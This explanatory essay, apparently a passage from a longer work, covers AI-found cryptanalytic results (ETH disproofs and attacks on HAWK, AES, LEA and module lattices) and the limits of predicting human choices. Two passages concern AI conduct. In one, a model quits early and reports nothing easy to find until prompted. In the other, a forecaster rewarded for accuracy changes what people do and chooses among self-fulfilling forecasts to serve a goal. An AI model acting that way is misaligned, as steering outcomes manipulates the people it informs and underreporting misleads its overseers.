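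Some finer results no longer follow. Suppose we have to choose one person from each of *k* groups of *k* people so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. Trying all combinations takes about *k*ᵏ, or 2^(*k* log *k*), steps. ETH implied that the factor log *k* in the exponent is unavoidable, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to show this. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the new algorithms aren't known to remove the factor in general. Stefan Szeider has therefore proposed keeping the claim that it is unavoidable as a separate hypothesis.

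The refutation also leads to new algorithms. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to convert any 3-SAT algorithm into one that sorts a network into clusters by adding or removing at most *k* links. For more than a decade, the best method had needed about 1.62ᵏ steps, apart from a polynomial term.

### Has anyone checked the disproofs?

The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review, along with Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had long doubted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). GeekWeek reports that academics criticised OpenAI for choosing its own reviewers. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the disproof as a claim under examination.

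Strong evidence already supports the result. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a system that checks every logical step, though OpenAI's Lean version has a slightly weaker bound, according to Computational Complexity. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs, and on 28 November Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Lance Fortnow, who runs Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast".

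A Lean check alone doesn't settle whether a theorem has been proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities examined the formal statement and ran the proof through several independent checkers, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

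### Does the refutation weaken ciphers?

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* explains that the disproofs don't directly break any encryption. One reason is that translating an attack on a cipher into 3-SAT makes the problem larger. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but describing all its internal calculations as 3-SAT rules might take 10,000 switches. An algorithm that cut the exponent to a tenth of the number of switches would still need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than trying every key.

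ETH also concerns the worst case, whereas cryptographers need problems that are hard on random keys. Breaking a one-way function requires a polynomial-time attack, which the new algorithms don't provide.

The refutation has some theoretical consequences for cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions recent attacks that use OpenAI's result to solve certain structured lattice problems in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers.

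### Claude's attacks on HAWK and AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who signed a message. It is a candidate in NIST's search for signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack after about 60 hours of work, for roughly $100,000.

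Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether finding one efficiently was possible. Mythos found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected work needed to recover a key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

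The attack still takes exponential time and is still impractical against larger versions of HAWK. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but remove much of the scheme's appeal.

Anthropic says that the researcher who supervised the work wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave practical advice, such as which software libraries to use. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

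The second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 has ten rounds, and the attack is on a version with seven. The best earlier attack of one type on this version had to try 256 values at one stage and look up each in a huge table. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other improvements the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

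Even so, the attacker must choose about 2¹⁰⁵ (4 × 10³¹) messages and see them all encrypted under the same key. That is impractical, and the attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds.

This discovery also cost about $100,000, and Claude did nearly all the work. In the first runs, it stopped early and reported that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting. In the final stage, people contributed only three short messages, telling it to aim for a publishable result. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the attack.

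Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes the HAWK and AES results as "very different in quality". The HAWK attack is also easier to check, because anyone can run it on a new key and see whether it works, whereas no one can run the AES attack.

Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Mythos reduced the number of encrypted messages needed from about 2⁹⁸ to under 2³⁰, and the attack runs in less than an hour on a desktop computer. It improved attacks on better-known functions only modestly, by less than tenfold for the SHA-1 hash function and the Salsa20 cipher. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a related benchmark in which models found a previously unknown attack on the SpoC cipher and an error in a published security proof.

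### Factoring an 896-bit number

In September 2026, an engineer factored the 896-bit challenge number RSA-896 with Claude's help. Researchers had factored an 829-bit number in 2020. By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest published method for ordinary computers, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Going from 896 bits to 2,048, the size of a typical real key, multiplies the work by roughly 35 billion.

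We would therefore expect a new record of this size from somewhat more computing power or better software. It would be alarming if records started to rise much faster than the number field sieve allows.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

Because of Shor's algorithm, many organisations are replacing RSA with schemes that use lattices. The most important is Kyber, which NIST standardised as ML-KEM. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers already support it, and that Signal and iMessage use it. Kyber relies on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes the calculations faster.

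On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) writes that if the result is correct, these structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical.

The Review Group, which includes cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, gives the running time as *n*^(O(log *n*)), where *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components, called the rank, is fixed. This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

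Such an algorithm can still be useless at practical sizes. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes *n*^(20 log₂ *n*) steps and an older method takes 2^(*n*/2). At *n* = 256, the new method takes 2¹²⁸⁰ steps and the old one takes 2¹²⁸. The new method is faster only when *n* is above about 6,400.

The Review Group estimates that the real algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest standard versions of ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already infeasible. The algorithm's advantage appears as *n* grows, but NIST fixed *n* at 256 in both standards. Stronger versions use more components instead, which steeply increases the algorithm's running time.

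Anthropic found no better attack on these standards for ordinary computers. It also found no better attack, for ordinary or quantum computers, on mainstream schemes that use unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and the Review Group regards this as meaningful evidence for their security against quantum computers. Schemes that use unstructured lattices are less efficient, but they may give an attacker less to exploit.

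The Review Group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but can't tell whether the improvements will reduce the computation it needs at the sizes people use. It recommends continuing to replace RSA, because breaking RSA would take far fewer quantum operations than this attack on its successors. It also advises choosing the highest security level an application can support and making schemes easy to swap. NIST had not commented when Ryan wrote on 1 December. He advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake made in a hurry could be more dangerous than the attack.

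### Asymptotic and practical breaks

An asymptotic break shows that the work needed to defeat a scheme grows more slowly with its size than people thought. A practical break recovers the secret at a size someone uses or might use, and either kind of break can occur without the other.

| Target | Does the work now grow more slowly? | Can anyone carry out the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| SIKE | Yes, it is polynomial | Yes, in about an hour on a laptop |
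| RSA, with a quantum computer | Yes, it is polynomial | Not until someone builds a large enough machine |
| 3-SAT | Yes, slightly less than exponential | Not at a size where it beats older methods |
| HAWK | Still exponential, but with a smaller exponent | Yes, for the smallest version |
| AES-128, seven of ten rounds | Not applicable, since its size is fixed | No |
| RSA-896 | No such result | Yes, but only for a key much shorter than those in use |
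| ML-KEM, with a quantum computer | Yes, if the component size *n* grows | No |

Only the last column matters directly to a forecaster with a deadline. An asymptotic result is still a warning, because it shows that the problem has structure later researchers may exploit better.

### When one scheme fails

Every break in the table concerns particular functions. The theorem linking the absence of cryptography to universal prediction applies only if efficient algorithms can invert every candidate one-way function. An efficient algorithm for inverting Levin's artificial function would meet that condition, and so would one for 3-SAT, but the new 3-SAT algorithms are far from polynomial time.

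Designers can guard against the failure of one scheme by combining it with another. Let *f* and *g* be two candidate one-way functions, and let *h*(*x*, *y*) be the pair *f*(*x*), *g*(*y*), with *x* and *y* chosen independently. Anyone who can invert *h* can also invert *f*, by picking a random *y*, computing *g*(*y*) and inverting *h* on the pair *f*(*x*), *g*(*y*). The same argument works for *g*, so *h* is one-way if either function is. The Review Group encourages combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

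### Does cleverness move the limits?

There is a good case that a hardness assumption that has survived human attackers may last only until a stronger solver examines it. Within five months, AI systems weakened a signature scheme (HAWK) that experts had studied for two years, overturned a conjecture from 1999 and found a new way to attack the structure behind the main replacement for RSA. Anthropic says that a year before the HAWK result, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. Impagliazzo told AFP that he had no idea what research would be like in a year.

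The case for continued trust is that none of these results breaks the full AES cipher, SHA-256, 2,048-bit RSA on an ordinary computer, or unstructured lattices. The schemes weakened most were new or had extra structure that designers had added for convenience or speed. Specialists had disagreed about ETH before it was refuted, and Williams told AFP that the refutation vindicated him. But most specialists still believe that one-way functions exist.

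AI systems can also prove that problems are hard, as in the November proofs that VP and VNP differ. Anthropic's proof has passed three independent machine checkers, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

The second reading seems better supported for now, but mainly for old functions with little structure. A stronger solver's failed attack is better evidence of hardness than a weaker solver's, provided we know how much effort went into it. The Review Group therefore asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into attacking each one.

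A solver can also get past a one-way function without inverting it if the input is easy to guess. Before Anthropic announced its lattice algorithm, Charles Hoskinson, who had received an advance briefing, posted a hash of the paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one produced the same hash, which required no flaw in the hash function.

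## Can a person always defeat a prediction of their own choice?

A courier comes to a junction where she can turn left or right. If she hears an AI system's forecast of which way she will turn, she can turn the other way. As long as she hears the forecast in time and wants to prove it wrong, no announced forecast can be correct, however intelligent the system is.

The program Q defeated the halting checker in the same way. Even a two-line program can read a forecast of its own output, "0" or "1", and print the other digit. Nobody can give this program a correct forecast, although anyone who sees the forecast it received knows what it will print.

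### Scriven's contrarian

A person can defeat a prediction without being told it if they can infer it from what the predictor does. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him against collisions. The driver can infer that the agent expects another accident, and may then drive carefully enough to avoid one.

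Scriven argues that some people would be unpredictable even if the predictor gave nothing away. He assumes three conditions:

1. The chooser decides rationally between two or more actions, and could take any of them.
2. She gains more by surprising the predictor than she can lose by taking a worse action.
3. She knows all the information the predictor has about her, and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

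Suppose turning left saves the courier time worth two euros, but a friend has bet her ten euros that the AI system can predict her turn. If the system's information implied that she would turn left, she could work this out and would turn right to win the bet, so the information would have implied something false. The same argument applies if it implied that she would turn right. Accurate information therefore can't imply either turn, and Scriven concludes that the predictor can't rationally make any forecast, even a secret one.

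The courier would also defeat a predictor that works out a forecast and then reverses it, a strategy readers often raise as an objection. The courier would duplicate the reversal too and act against whatever forecast came last. With forty doors, reversing a forecast is also little use, since it only rules out one door.

### Can both sides finish calculating?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had relied on a hidden premise that the predictor can finish calculating what the chooser will do and the chooser can finish duplicating that calculation. Each may be able to finish against some opponents, but Scriven's argument requires both to finish against each other.

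Suppose the AI system predicts the courier by simulating her, which takes 10 per cent more steps than she takes herself. If she has time for a million steps before the junction, the system needs 1.1 million. She can't duplicate a calculation that long, so she never learns the forecast. If she has time for two million steps, she could duplicate it, but the system would then need 2.2 million steps to finish simulating her, and would have to guess if it ran for only 1.1 million.

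Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it. Scriven wanted to show that there could be a single chooser who defeats every predictor, which doesn't follow from this. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

Scriven could instead imagine a chooser who delays her decision until she finishes her calculations. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then take unlimited time too. Unless both could finish, they would calculate forever, and the courier would never make the turn.

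This reply seems right, and it is consistent with the results about programs. Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but another predictor predicts that sequence correctly.

Scriven's argument does apply to predictors that are simple enough to copy. If the courier knows that a colleague always bets she will start at the bakery on Tuesdays, she can win every Tuesday. The third condition fails when the predictor is an AI system that has more information than she does and calculates faster. She might fulfil its forecast by accident. Suppose she turns left because she thinks the system has information about her quarrel with the baker and will predict a right turn. If the system has no record of the quarrel, it may have predicted left.

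Takács uses a paradox of this kind in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* to argue against scientific determinism. Scriven concluded only that determinism doesn't imply predictability. The two-line program supports Scriven's conclusion, because it is deterministic and still falsifies every forecast it reads.

### Secret and sealed forecasts

A forecast can still be correct if the chooser can neither see it nor work it out. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One evening, scientists scan his apartment and his brain, and lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates him. In the morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The scientists then open the safe and show him that the computer has reached the same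 result.

Krumm and Müller use the story to argue that the speed of a prediction can't determine whether John has free will, since the computer might finish before or after breakfast. Even if John is as contrary as Scriven's chooser, he can defeat the prediction only if he sees it before he cooks.

A computer system can seal a forecast without a safe by publishing the forecast's hash in advance, as Hoskinson did with a paper's title. It should add a long random number to the forecast before hashing it, so that the courier can't find the predicted door by hashing all forty possibilities.

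A forecast is harder to keep secret once someone acts on it. If a rival courier is already waiting outside the bakery, our courier can guess what the AI system predicted. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with good hidden information to save it until there is a lot to gain.

In 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay pointed out a further problem, which affects even people who aren't trying to be contrary. Suppose a complete scan of the courier's brain implies that she will turn left after hesitating for a minute. The forecast may be correct while it is secret. If she reads and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state that the scan recorded, so she may do something else, such as turn left without hesitating. Scriven's argument is about whether a predictor can infer a forecast, while MacKay's is about whether the chooser can believe it without making it out of date.

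The predictor could allow for this by looking for a forecast that would still be true after she believed it. No such forecast exists for Scriven's contrarian, but one may exist for many other people and for large groups.

### Public forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because a forecast published with authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) with a theorem about prices, and Herbert Simon published a similar result about elections the same year.

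Suppose people are less likely to vote if they expect a high turnout. If the published forecast is *F* per cent, the turnout is 70 − 0.4*F* per cent. A forecast that ignored its own effect would be wrong, but we can look for one that equals the turnout it causes:

*F* = 70 − 0.4*F*, so 1.4*F* = 70 and *F* = 50.

A forecast of 50 per cent lowers the turnout from 70 to 50 and comes true. A forecaster could also approach this number by publishing each result as the next forecast:

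| Published forecast | Turnout |
|---|---|
| 70% | 42% |
| 42% | 53.2% |
| 53.2% | 48.7% |
| 48.7% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 50% |

Each error is 0.4 times the one before, so the forecasts get closer to 50. If voters reacted more strongly, with a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.4, a forecast of 50 could still be correct, but this method wouldn't reach it, because an error of 10 points would grow to 12, then 14.4.

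The response can also be curved. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the general argument with a square whose horizontal axis shows the forecast and whose vertical axis shows the outcome. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, it forms an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast and the outcome are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

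A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If voters in our example reacted only half as strongly, turnout would be 70 − 0.2*F*. A forecast of 50 would then produce a turnout of 60, and the correct forecast would be about 58.3.

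There may also be several forecasts that would each come true if published. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. A forecast that almost nobody will withdraw might be correct if published, and so might a forecast that almost everyone will. By choosing which one to publish, the forecaster partly chooses what happens. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests that an AI system might be safer if it reached its forecast by repeated correction, as in the table, because it wouldn't be selecting among the possible outcomes to serve a goal.

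### When the response jumps

Simon's result requires voters' response to a forecast to be continuous, and Scriven objected that in elections it may not be. Suppose 54 per cent of voters support a candidate, but 8 per cent of all voters would desert her if a forecast showed her winning. She would get 54 per cent of the vote after any forecast of 50 per cent or less, and 46 per cent after any higher forecast. No forecast is correct, because the response jumps at 50 per cent. If only 3 per cent would desert her, a forecast of 51 per cent would come true.

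*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think the 1954 theorems rarely apply because real responses are seldom continuous. Whether a response is continuous probably depends on the case. A large crowd may respond almost smoothly if each person changes their mind at a different point, but one person choosing between two streets does not.

The contrarian courier always turns the opposite way to the one forecast. The AI system can avoid being wrong only by announcing a probability. Suppose that when it gives a left turn a probability of *p*, she turns left with probability 1 − *p*. A forecast of 50 per cent is then correct, which Scriven overlooked when he claimed that a contrarian could defeat statistical forecasts by following this rule.

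A more determined contrarian would turn right whenever the forecast for left was 50 per cent or higher, and left whenever it was lower. No single probability is correct for her, because every forecast makes it certain which way she will turn. But the AI system could choose at random each morning between forecasts of 49 and 51 per cent, with an equal chance of each. On average, the forecast is then 50 per cent and she turns left half the time.

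*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that random forecasts can be right on average in this way for any response, even one with jumps. An efficient learner can find them without knowing the response in advance, by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes. This takes many rounds in which people respond in the same way, so it wouldn't help with a single election.

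Such forecasts may be useless, because someone who believes the courier's 49 or 51 per cent learns almost nothing about where she will turn. Perdomo gives an example in which an event is one percentage point more likely than any forecast up to 50 per cent, and one point less likely than any higher forecast. Random forecasts close to 50 per cent are right on average but have a mean squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If the forecaster always announces 0, the event happens only 1 per cent of the time, and the error falls to 0.01. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may therefore do better by changing what people do than by describing it.

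### Can you foresee your own decision?

The courier might also try to predict herself. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, treats any decision-maker as a computer program, because a computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain. By the halting argument, no general method can determine, for every decision-maker, whether they will ever reach a decision.

Real decisions usually have deadlines, so Lloyd counts no answer by the deadline as a "no". For example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight. The decision is then computable, but the time hierarchy theorem implies that any general method of predicting it must sometimes take more steps than the decider.

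Lloyd applies the same argument to deciders who try to predict their own decisions. To foresee her decision in this way, the courier would have to go through the same reasoning or its equivalent and also do the work of simulating it, so she could decide at least as quickly by just reasoning. As Lloyd puts it, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." He thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are determined. In his "Turing test", a decider answers whether it can reason, model its own behaviour and predict its own decisions. A decider that truthfully answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third will probably believe it has free will.

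Lloyd also writes that anyone else predicting our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computation as we do. His proof doesn't show this, because a particular decider can be easy to predict, such as a thermostat, which Lloyd counts as a simple decider.

The theorem also counts steps instead of seconds, so it doesn't rule out prediction by an outsider with a faster machine. Suppose, for illustration, that the courier's decision takes 10¹⁵ steps over ten seconds, and that simulating it takes a hundred times as many. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in a tenth of a second. Lloyd accepts that a fast enough simulation could reach someone's decision first, though he says that simulating a human decider is beyond the most powerful supercomputers. The predictor would also need an accurate enough description of the courier's brain and surroundings.

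Krumm and Müller conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the output of every program must simulate most of them step by step. If this holds for people, the computer in the safe had to represent John's thoughts about his wife in some form. Krumm and Müller haven't proved the conjecture, and predicting a single choice may take much less than a full simulation. Lloyd's wife knew what he would order for lunch before he did. For years they ate at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt that he might order anything, and always chose the half plate of chile rellenos.

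## How predictable are people in practice?

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting human text is harder than writing it. He was answering people who thought a language model trained to predict human text could never become more intelligent than the writers.

Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but the product comes first on the page, so a model that predicts the text from left to right has to factor it. Similarly, if a page prints the hash of a sentence before the sentence, the model has to invert the hash function, while the author only had to compute it.

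Yudkowsky's other examples need no mathematics. A scientific paper reports results that its authors learned only by running the experiment. Predicting a person's mistake requires knowledge that the person lacks. Finally, he imagines asking someone to make up random words. She says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa", and a mind that has read all her social media posts gives a 20 per cent probability to her next word, "mongo". Anyone could make up the word, but predicting it that well would take a mind far beyond ours.

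The argument proves that a model that already predicts as well as any person could still reduce its errors, but not that any model can make the best possible predictions. If the hash function is one-way, no efficient predictor can recover a long random sentence from its hash. If the speaker was equally likely to say any of a million made-up words, even a perfect predictor could give "mongo" only a one in a million chance.

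Several commenters made similar objections. One imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, but a player with no skill can win a third of the games. Another compared a person's random errors to lottery numbers, which no realistic mind would waste effort predicting. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the claim that learning from human text limits a model to human abilities. He is right about that, but we need experiments to find out how predictable people are.

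### Trying to be random

People are bad at acting randomly. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine to guess which of two options a person would choose next. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53 per cent, which is far more than luck would explain.

His colleague Claude Shannon built a simpler machine. It recorded whether the player won or lost a round, whether she then switched or repeated her choice, and whether she won or lost the next round. That gives eight possible situations. If the player had done the same thing the last two times she was in the current situation, the machine bet that she would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

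Scott Aaronson wrote a program that predicts which key people will press next when they try to type Fs and Ds at random. For each of the 32 possible patterns of five presses, it counts how often each key came next. If someone has typed FDFDF six times and followed it with D five times, the program predicts D when the pattern comes up again. Aaronson recalls in *Quantum Computing since Democritus* (2013) that it was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and that he couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked. One student, who said he "just used his free will", held it to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

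If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time on every press, each press still has about 0.88 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. The predictor would win a lot of money over a long series of bets, but it would have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong on any given press.

### Where people go

Habits are much easier to predict. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied the movements of 50,000 mobile phone users over three months. Billing records showed the nearest phone tower whenever someone used their phone, and each tower covered about three square kilometres. A typical user's location was unknown for about 70 per cent of hours, so the researchers estimated the entropy that complete records would have given. They excluded the 5,000 users with the most gaps, and checked the method on 100 people whose location they knew every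 hour.

If a typical user had moved at random among the towers she visited, her location each hour would have had about 6 bits of entropy, the same uncertainty as choosing among 64 equally likely places. Given the order and timing of her actual movements, it had only 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely places.

An inequality by Robert Fano converts this entropy into a limit on accuracy. If someone moves among *N* places with entropy *S*, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

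*S* = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1).

H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The other term is the greatest possible uncertainty about where the person is when the guess is wrong. For *N* = 64 and Π = 0.93, the terms are about 0.37 and 0.42 and add up to roughly 0.8. So no predictor could be right more than about 93 per cent of the time.

Song and colleagues found a limit close to 93 per cent for most users, including those who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres, and at least 80 per cent for every user. They didn't try to predict anyone's movements. The closest they came was calculating how often people were at their most usual tower for that hour of the week, which was about 70 per cent of the time on average and 90 per cent at night.

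These figures include correct predictions that someone asleep at home will still be there an hour later. If a person changes location four times a day, a forecaster who always says "the same place as an hour ago" is right for 20 of the 24 hours, or 83 per cent of the time, but misses every move.

Moves are harder to predict. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2018) found that 20 to 25 per cent of moves were to places the person had not visited before, and that people visited about 70 per cent of places only once. A predictor that chooses only among places a person has already visited is therefore wrong about at least a fifth of that person's moves. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that accuracy also falls markedly when location data are more precise. Our courier, for example, might visit a dozen doors within the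 area of one tower, and tower data would record them all as one location.

The 93 per cent limit is also an estimate, and it varies with the data. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* puts it at 88 per cent for 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. Song's method uses a compression algorithm to estimate the entropy of each person's movements, as *The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability* explains. This method can miss patterns that a better predictor would find, and some neural networks have since been more accurate than the estimated limit for their data.

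Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *BER-PEF* that the true limit of predictability is unobservable in real data and depends on what information the predictor has. They therefore test methods of estimating the limit on data that they scramble more and more. A good estimate should fall as scrambling removes the patterns, and stay close to what the best predictors achieve.

The limit applies only to predicting the next location. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* warns against confusing it with a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict. If the AI system had a 93 per cent chance of naming each of the courier's forty stops correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole round right on about one morning in eighteen.

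### Single choices in experiments

Mobility records mostly show routines. The largest test so far of predicting people's choices in unfamiliar situations comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025). In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They then further trained Meta's language model Llama on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested how well the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of the rest.

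They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent. The table converts their other scores in the same way:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
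| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None |

Centaur was better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. But a typical probability of 64 per cent leaves a lot of uncertainty about what a particular person will do. The logical reasoning questions came from a law school admission test that normally gives five options per question. If these did too, a predictor that gave every option 20 per cent would have scored slightly better than Centaur.

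Centaur was better at reproducing the behaviour of a whole group. In one task, some people learn only from past rewards, some plan using a model of how the task works, and others mix the two. The players Centaur simulated showed the same range of strategies.

Much of the criticism of Centaur is about whether it explains the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. They think it could learn to fit impossible data equally well, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match people's outputs without thinking as they do.

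Even a forecaster who only wants correct predictions may need a model that thinks like a person, because a model without the right mechanisms may fail in situations unlike its training data. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given human participants the text versions of the experiments that Centaur receives. The original experiments often used pictures and time limits, so we don't know how people would behave in the text versions.

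### Simulated survey respondents

Other researchers have used language models to imitate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their answers.

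A larger set of tests was less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people and their "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but models given only a person's demographic details did equally well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2.

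A model can have high accuracy and low correlation at the same time. If most people rate a product 3 or 4 out of 5, a model that always answers 3.5 will be close to nearly everyone's rating, but its answers won't show who likes the product more. The detailed personal data did improve the correlation, so the twins captured a little about individuals.

Predictions about groups were much better. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, such as how much a message would change people's opinions on average. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.85.

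Groups are easier to predict than individuals because individual differences partly cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 people independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting. Each person's decision has 0.97 bits of entropy, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss, but turnout will be between 59 and 61 per cent about 95 times in 100. The differences may not cancel out if people copy one another, as they do in a bank run.

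### Forecasting tournaments

Many questions in forecasting tournaments are about elections, wars and prices, which depend on the actions of many people or of a few leaders. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

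After adjustment for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The Institute extrapolated that language models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In a Metaculus tournament in summer 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic had already come eighth, ahead of most human entrants.

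These results show that AI systems can compete with good human forecasters, but not how much better than humans a forecaster could become. If an event has a 30 per cent chance given everything anyone could know, even the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

### Life outcomes and long-range plans

Forecasts of individual lives over several years have been poor. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, such as the child's grades or whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They trained their models on half the families, whose outcomes they could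 see.

The organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. They scored them by R², which is 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect model. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error (the root mean square) is only about 11 per cent smaller than from always guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is 2.5 per cent smaller.

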